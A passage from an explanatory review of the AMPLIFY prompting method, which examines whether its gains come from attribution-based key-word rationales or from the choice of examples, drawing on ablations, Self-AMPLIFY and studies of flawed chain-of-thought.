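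This pattern could arise if the main table reports the best result found for each task. Choosing settings by their test scores makes a method look better than it is, because some settings score highest by luck. The paper doesn't say how the settings were chosen. Even so, using k = 5 and s = 10 for every task would lower the averages by only 0.5 points for GPT-3 and 0.1 for GPT-3.5.

With two key words and five examples, AMPLIFY's average lead over chain-of-thought prompting shrinks to 1.0 point for GPT-3 and 3.1 for GPT-3.5. In that setting, GPT-3 scores 52.6 percent on Causal Judgment, lower than with an answer-only prompt. With five key words each, using ten examples instead of five adds 2.2 points for GPT-3 and 3.2 for GPT-3.5. Krishna and colleagues don't state how many examples their baseline prompts contained. If the baselines had fewer than ten, some of AMPLIFY's lead could come from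 a longer prompt.

### Would current models gain as much?

The best newer models could not gain as much on the same tasks. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) reports that they had passed 90 percent on BIG-Bench Hard, which left them less than 10 points to gain. It also reports that developers had stopped using the benchmark to evaluate new models.

AMPLIFY is also harder to use when the target model is highly accurate, because it builds its prompt from questions that the model got wrong. Snarks has about 142 questions outside the test set. A model that answers 95 percent of them correctly gets about seven wrong, which is too few for a prompt with ten examples.

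Kazemi and colleagues replaced each BIG-Bench Hard task with a harder one that tests a similar skill. For the five BIG-Bench Hard tasks in AMPLIFY's main experiments, the replacements and results were:

| Old task | Harder replacement | Best score, early 2025 (%) | Random guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snarks | Sarcasm in three pairs of Reddit posts and replies | 38.5 | 12.5 |
| Causal Judgment | Harder questions about causes | 54.5 | 38.0 |
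| Ruin Names | The funniest caption for a *New Yorker* cartoon | 23.0 | 10.0 |
| Formal Fallacies | Logic puzzles with distracting clues | 67.5 | 15.4 |
| Salient Translation | Working out the rules of an unfamiliar language | 19.5 | 0.0 |

Much stronger models have appeared since, so these scores don't show what current models can do. When Kazemi and colleagues compared OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini with GPT-4o, the reasoning model gained most on counting, planning and arithmetic, and least on common sense, humor, sarcasm and causation. Krishna and colleagues recommend AMPLIFY for tasks like those in the second group, so such a method may still have been useful after reasoning models arrived.

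Whether AMPLIFY would help strong models depends partly on whether they still benefit from solved examples, and in math they often don't. Cheng and colleagues tested recent open models, including the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, on GSM8K and a harder set of competition problems. Eight worked examples generally gave no better accuracy than a plain instruction to reason step by step. Earlier comparisons had favored examples partly because common evaluation software took the last number in a reply as the answer, which misread many replies from models that had seen no examples to copy. When Cheng and colleagues replaced half of the text in the examples with "XXX," the largest Qwen2.5 model sometimes did just as well. Older models such as Llama 2 7B did improve with examples. AMPLIFY was tested on GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which are older still, so its gains may come from using models that needed examples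 more.

Examples can even lower accuracy. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave five reasoning models worked solutions to problems similar to the one they had to solve. On AIME 2025, a math competition, one solution lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 percent, and three lowered it by up to 35 percent. The models tended to treat the new problem as if it were the old one and copy its steps. But GPT-4.1's score rose from 34 to 48 percent when it first extracted general lessons from an example and then solved the problem without seeing the example's solution. AMPLIFY's short rationales may avoid the drop in accuracy because they contain no steps to copy, but they also lack general lessons.

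Results from 2026 are more favorable to examples. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) found that two reasoning models, QwQ and DeepSeek-R1, improved steadily on math as the number of worked examples grew, while Llama 3.3, which is not a reasoning model, got worse. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) tested three recent commercial models on tracking positions on an artificial graph, with little or no reasoning allowed. All three improved substantially with examples, and GPT-6.1-Terra passed 80 percent after 32 examples. So strong models can still learn from examples, at least when the task is unfamiliar, but AMPLIFY's tasks mostly test skills that such models already have.

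AMPLIFY also makes the model write a rationale before its answer, which can itself lower accuracy. *The Curse of CoT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on nine datasets where the model must infer a rule from examples, such as how one grid of symbols turns into another. The examples contained no rationales. Models scored 5.1 points higher on average when they answered directly than when they reasoned first. Part of the reason was that reasoning put more text between the examples and the answer. Having a model recite Shakespeare's sonnets at that point also generally lowered accuracy. But the shortest recitation was about 150 tokens, and an AMPLIFY rationale is a single sentence, so the effect should be small. The tasks also depended on finding a hidden rule, which has little in common with detecting sarcasm.

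Nobody appears to have published a test of AMPLIFY itself on a model released in 2025 or 2026. The nearest substitute is *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026), which tested four models from 2024, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B. Its prompts, like AMPLIFY's, were built from questions that the target model had got wrong, but its rationales were prose explanations rather than lists of key words. Two of its six tasks are among the seven in AMPLIFY's main experiments.

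| Average accuracy of four models (%) | Snarks | Causal Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 56.6 | 58.7 |
| No examples, told to reason step by step | 75.2 | 64.8 |
| Six examples, no explanations | 58.7 | 61.9 |
| Six examples, explanations by the target model | 55.6 | 65.0 |
| Six examples, explanations by o3-mini | 81.4 | 65.4 |

On Snarks, prompts with o3-mini's explanations scored 22.7 points higher than prompts with examples alone, a gain as large as those in the AMPLIFY paper. An instruction to reason step by step, with no examples, produced most of that gain. On Causal Judgment, the same instruction scored within 0.6 points of the prompt with the best explanations. The prompts with explanations also asked the model to explain its own answer, so some of their advantage over plain examples probably came from the model's own reasoning. A test of AMPLIFY on newer models would therefore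 need to compare it with a plain request to reason, a baseline that the 2023 paper did not include.

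## Do the explanations cause the gain, or the choice of examples?

An AMPLIFY prompt uses different examples from an answer-only prompt, lists key words for each example, and leads the target model to write its own key words before answering. Any of these three differences could raise accuracy. Krishna and colleagues varied several parts of the method one at a time, but never tested the selected examples without the key words.

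### Random examples remove most of the gain

One experiment kept the rationales and changed only the rule for choosing examples. AMPLIFY normally takes the examples with the highest MCS, which are those the proxy misclassified most confidently. The experiment also tried random examples, those with the lowest MCS, and those with the most faithful explanations, where altering the key words changed the proxy's output most.

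| Average accuracy over the seven tasks (%) | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only prompt | 56.8 | 60.8 |
| Rationales, random examples | 59.3 | 62.0 |
| Rationales, most faithful explanations | 64.3 | 69.7 |
| Rationales, lowest MCS | 65.4 | 69.8 |
| Rationales, highest MCS | 67.2 | 72.7 |
| No rationales, highest MCS | not tested | not tested |

With random examples, the key words added only 2.5 points for GPT-3 and 1.2 for GPT-3.5. Nearly all of GPT-3's gain came from Snarks, and its average gain on the other six tasks was 0.2. GPT-3.5 did worse on four of the seven tasks than it did with an answer-only prompt. So the key words helped both models very little until AMPLIFY also chose the examples.

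Random examples scored below low-MCS examples in all 14 combinations of model and task, which is puzzling. If a high MCS marks a useful example, random examples should score between the low-MCS and high-MCS ones. The lowest-MCS examples may include questions that the proxy answered correctly, whose key words would explain a right answer, but that doesn't explain why a random mixture does worse than either extreme. The paper doesn't say how many random draws each figure represents, but an unlucky draw is unlikely to explain the low scores on all seven tasks.

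Examples with the most faithful rationales scored about 3 points lower on average than the highest-MCS examples and no better than the lowest-MCS ones. This is also puzzling, because the most faithful rationales should have worked best if rationales help by accurately conveying what the proxy relied on. Krishna and colleagues conclude that faithful explanations alone may not be enough. The comparison slightly favors the highest-MCS examples, though, because their scores are the main results, which appear to be the best found for each task.

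The most important control is the untested row in the table, which would show AMPLIFY's selected examples with answers only. The answer-only baseline followed the procedure of earlier papers, so it presumably used different examples. The selected examples might have produced most of the gain without rationales, or they might have been useless without them. The first possibility is less likely given the 2026 tests by Dhaini and colleagues, in which examples the target model had got wrong added only 2 to 3 points when shown without explanations.

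### Proxies that could not do the tasks

The key words came from proxy models that mostly could not do the tasks themselves. The table compares GPT-2's own accuracy with GPT-3.5's accuracy when GPT-2 was the proxy.

| Accuracy (%) | Guessing | GPT-2, untuned | GPT-2, fine-tuned | GPT-3.5, answer-only | GPT-3.5, untuned proxy | GPT-3.5, fine-tuned proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snarks | 50.0 | 38.8 | 47.2 | 75.0 | 88.8 | 91.6 |
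| Causal Judgment | 50.0 | 44.7 | 55.2 | 57.8 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Ruin Names | 25.0 | 7.8 | 26.9 | 69.6 | 65.1 | 77.5 |
| Formal Fallacies | 50.0 | 50.5 | 54.4 | 51.4 | 48.3 | 59.8 |
| Salient Translation | 16.7 | 14.0 | 27.1 | 43.2 | 57.7 | 60.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.0 | 7.4 | 29.1 | 75.7 | 71.9 | 77.9 |
| Coin Flip | 50.0 | 45.2 | 59.4 | 52.9 | 55.4 | 65.3 |

Untuned GPT-2 scored below chance on six of the seven tasks. Even after fine-tuning, it scored slightly below chance on Snarks, one of the tasks where AMPLIFY helped most. Krishna and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 understands language well enough to pick out useful words even when it can't solve the problem. This is possible, since noticing that a word matters is easier than working out what follows from it. But the results are equally consistent with almost any words from the question being good enough.

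Fine-tuning the proxy helped the target model. GPT-3 averaged 62.2 percent with an untuned proxy, 65.0 percent when the proxy was fine-tuned for 10 passes through the training data, and 67.2 percent after 200 passes. The corresponding averages for GPT-3.5 were 65.4, 68.4 and 72.7 percent. Krishna and colleagues emphasize that the untuned proxy comes close to the best result on most tasks, and conclude that fine-tuning may not always be necessary. That conclusion is too generous, because the untuned proxy left GPT-3.5 3.1 to 4.5 points below its answer-only score on Ruin Names, Formal Fallacies and CommonsenseQA. With GPT-3, it brought large gains only on Snarks and Ruin Names, and the change on the other five tasks was between −0.2 and +1.7 points.

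Fine-tuning the proxy improves the answers, but the experiment doesn't show whether the gain comes from better key words or from a different choice of examples. AMPLIFY uses the proxy to rank examples by MCS and to pick the key words, and fine-tuning can change the ranking as well as the key words.

The results with BERT as the proxy weaken the case that a more accurate proxy is more useful. Untuned BERT and untuned GPT-2 had the same average accuracy on the seven tasks, 29.8 percent. Yet GPT-3.5 averaged 68.0 percent with untuned BERT as its proxy, 2.6 points more than with untuned GPT-2, and beat its answer-only score on every task. On Coin Flip, untuned BERT's accuracy was 51.1 percent, close to chance, but GPT-3's accuracy rose from 54.7 to 65.4 percent with key words from untuned BERT. With fine-tuned BERT, GPT-3.5 averaged 70.7 percent. For GPT-3 with fine-tuned BERT, the paper reports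 an average of 68.0 percent, but the seven scores average 64.4, below the 67.2 percent GPT-3 averaged with fine-tuned GPT-2.

Using a larger version of GPT-2 as the proxy instead of the small one, with neither fine-tuned, raised GPT-3.5's average from 65.4 to 69.3. Krishna and colleagues present this as proof that a more capable proxy can replace fine-tuning. The larger proxy beat chain-of-thought prompting on six tasks and lost to it on Coin Flip, by 59.6 to 61.0.

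### The attribution method made little difference

Krishna and colleagues also compared four ways of computing the attribution scores.

| Average accuracy over the seven tasks (%) | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla Gradients | 64.9 | 68.6 |
| Contrastive gradients | 65.7 | 70.1 |
| Gradient × Input | 67.0 | 72.5 |
| Contrastive Gradient × Input | 67.3 | 71.5 |

On average, the worst explanation method trailed the best by 2.4 points on GPT-3 and 3.9 on GPT-3.5, and all four scored well above answer-only prompting. Results varied more on individual tasks. On Ruin Names, GPT-3.5 scored 77.5 with Gradient × Input but 65.1 with Vanilla Gradients, which is below its answer-only score.

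One reading is that the four methods choose much the same words. They all use gradients, and short questions have few words to choose from. Even two random choices of five words from a nine-word sentence would share nearly three words on average. The other reading is that the exact words matter little. The paper doesn't report how much the methods' choices overlapped, but Pruthi and colleagues found low overlap between methods, which is some evidence against the first reading.

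The results for Vanilla Gradients suggest more clearly that the choice of examples causes the gain. On tasks with two possible answers, this method should produce the same key words for the right label as for the wrong one. If AMPLIFY depended on words that support the correct answer, Vanilla Gradients should do worst on those tasks. It trailed Gradient × Input there by only 1.1 points on GPT-3 and 2.4 on GPT-3.5, but by 3.4 and 5.9 on the three tasks with more options, where it should have less trouble.

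Krishna and colleagues warn in the paper's appendix that AMPLIFY may inherit known problems of post hoc explanations. Two methods can disagree about which words mattered for the same prediction, and a small change to the input can produce a very different explanation. If it matters little which words the explanations pick out, these problems would do AMPLIFY little harm, but it would then be hard to credit the explanations with the gain.

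### When the model explains itself

*Self-AMPLIFY*, which Milan Bhan and three colleagues presented at the EMNLP conference in 2024, comes closest to supplying the missing control. They tested four small models: the 7-billion-parameter versions of Mistral, Zephyr and Gemma, and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma. The five datasets were Snarks, Causal Judgment, CommonsenseQA, ARC Challenge (school science) and Social IQa (social situations).

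With no proxy model to rank the examples, the method chooses either questions the target model got right or questions it got wrong. The rationales are key words identified by an attribution method (DeepLift or KernelSHAP), key words the model names itself, or a three-step explanation the model writes in prose.

Bhan and colleagues ran AMPLIFY, Auto-CoT and their own method on the same examples, so only the rationales differed. The comparison therefore leaves out AMPLIFY's ranking by MCS. For AMPLIFY, they fine-tuned BERT as the proxy and used DeepLift for the explanations. They don't mention the plain prompt, which has only questions and answers, when they say the methods shared examples. But it very probably used the same ones, because they report separate plain scores for the examples the model got right and those it got wrong.

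The averages below are calculated from their results, with five datasets and both kinds of examples for each model.

| Average accuracy (%) | Plain prompt | Auto-CoT | AMPLIFY | *Self-AMPLIFY*, DeepLift key words | *Self-AMPLIFY*, prose explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 53.5 | 60.7 | 58.0 | 61.1 | 65.4 |
| Zephyr-7B | 50.8 | 56.4 | 58.0 | 57.6 | 59.2 |
| Gemma-7B | 52.9 | 53.8 | 53.8 | 57.0 | 61.0 |
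| Gemma-2B | 40.6 | 39.2 | 40.2 | 39.1 | 41.6 |

AMPLIFY's rationales improved on the plain prompt in 23 of 30 comparisons using the 7-billion-parameter models, by 4.2 points on average. The improvement was statistically significant at the 5 percent level in six of the 30, five of them with Zephyr. It was largest on Snarks and Causal Judgment, which had fewer than 40 test questions each. The plain prompt mostly scored below 50 percent on these two-option tasks, so part of the gain there only raised a model to the level of guessing. On the other three datasets, AMPLIFY gained 6.7 points with Zephyr, 0.7 with Mistral and 0.1 with Gemma-7B.

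The BERT proxies again did poorly on some of the tasks. They scored 25.7 percent on ARC Challenge and 20.9 percent on CommonsenseQA, close to chance on both. Zephyr's accuracy on those two datasets still rose by 3.4 to 11.7 points.

Prose explanations did better than key words. Across the three larger models they averaged 61.9 percent, compared with 58.6 for DeepLift's key words and 56.6 for AMPLIFY. Auto-CoT averaged 57.0, about the same as AMPLIFY, but its results depended heavily on the examples. It writes its reasoning without seeing the correct answer, so it tends to produce faulty demonstrations for questions the model had got wrong. When the examples were questions the model had got right, Auto-CoT averaged 59.3 percent and AMPLIFY 56.2.

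None of the methods improved Gemma-2B much. In a separate test with five runs per setting, AMPLIFY beat the plain prompt only on Social IQa, and it averaged 40.4 percent against the plain prompt's 42.8. Bhan and colleagues attribute this to the model's small size and weaker reasoning.

### Random key words

In the most informative experiment in *Self-AMPLIFY*, Bhan and colleagues replaced the key words with random ones. They ran the experiment ten times on Mistral-7B, with new examples each time.

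| Mistral-7B, average accuracy over five datasets (%) | Examples it had got right | Examples it had got wrong | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 54.0 | 51.8 | 52.9 |
| Random key words | 54.8 | 54.4 | 54.6 |
| KernelSHAP key words | 57.4 | 57.5 | 57.5 |
| DeepLift key words | 57.1 | 58.4 | 57.7 |
| Key words Mistral named itself | 56.9 | 58.3 | 57.6 |

Random key words raised scores by 1.7 points over the plain prompt, and chosen key words raised them by about 3 more. Scores varied by 2 to 8 points from run to run, so the differences on single datasets are uncertain. But the chosen key words beat the random ones in 28 of 30 comparisons, which is unlikely to be chance. An earlier version of *Self-AMPLIFY* found the same pattern in six runs on ARC Challenge, where random key words scored 61.6 and 63.9 percent and chosen ones scored between 67.0 and 69.0 percent.

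So the content of the rationales matters, at least for this model, but the test doesn't show how. Random lists in the examples leave out information about those examples. They may also teach the model to write arbitrary words about the new question, which could be what lowers its accuracy.

### Wrong reasons that still worked

Two papers from 2022 had already found that rationales can be wrong and still help. In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) rewrote the reasoning in chain-of-thought examples so that it no longer led to the answer. In one example, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The altered reasoning subtracts 32 from 42, introduces an unexplained 6, and still ends at the correct answer, 39.

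| InstructGPT's score (%) | GSM8K | Bamboogle (multi-step factual questions) |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 15.4 | 20.6 |
| Valid reasoning | 48.5 | 45.2 |
| Invalid reasoning | 39.5 | 39.4 |
| Reasoning about something else | 11.0 | 23.9 |

Prompts with invalid reasoning kept 80 to 90 percent of the performance achieved with valid reasoning, and about three-quarters of the gain over prompts with no reasoning. Reasoning unrelated to the question, such as a passage about someone donating her hair, removed nearly all the benefit on Bamboogle and hurt performance on GSM8K. Wang and colleagues conclude that the examples mostly show the model what form its output should take, and that its ability to reason comes from earlier training. AMPLIFY's key words always come from the question, so even badly chosen ones are relevant to it, which is what mattered in these tests.

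Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Text and Patterns*, found similar tolerance for errors in three of four tasks. Wrong sums in the examples, such as 5 + 3 = 7, lowered the accuracy of PaLM, a Google model, on GSM8K only from 27.4 to 24.4 percent. The exception was judging whether a sentence about an athlete is plausible, such as "Jamal Murray was perfect from the line." The rationale names the player's sport and the sport the activity belongs to. When the examples named the wrong sport, accuracy fell from 93.7 to 46.0 percent, well below PaLM's 71.1 percent with no rationales. AMPLIFY's tasks are more like this one than like arithmetic, so the tolerance for wrong reasons may not extend to misleading key words.

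### Weighing the three explanations

Naming clues before answering probably accounts for little of the gain. Krishna and colleagues' prompts with random examples also encouraged the model to name clues first, but raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 points. Random key words raised Mistral's accuracy by a similar amount, except on Causal Judgment, where it rose from 36.6 to 46.6 percent, still below the accuracy of guessing.

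The choice of examples has a much larger effect in the original experiments, where using the examples with the highest MCS instead of random ones added 7.9 points for GPT-3 and 10.7 for GPT-3.5. But difficult examples don't seem to help by themselves. With the plain prompt, Mistral scored 2.2 points lower on average when its examples were questions it had got wrong. That test did not rank the examples by MCS, and Mistral is a much smaller model than GPT-3, so AMPLIFY's selected examples might still have worked without rationales.

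The effect of the key words may depend on the choice of examples. Chosen key words added about 3 points to Mistral's accuracy when the examples were questions it had answered correctly, and about 6 when they were questions it had got wrong. The earlier version of *Self-AMPLIFY* found a sharper contrast on 145 Snarks questions. For both Mistral and Zephyr, all three kinds of key words lowered accuracy with examples the model had got right, and raised it by 7.6 to 22.8 points with examples it had got wrong. This fits Krishna and colleagues' idea of a "corrective signal," in which a mistake helps the model when the prompt also points to what it missed.

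Even if that account is right, the prompt may not need attribution scores. The key words that Mistral generated when given the correct answer worked as well as those computed with DeepLift or KernelSHAP, and generating them took one extra request per example.
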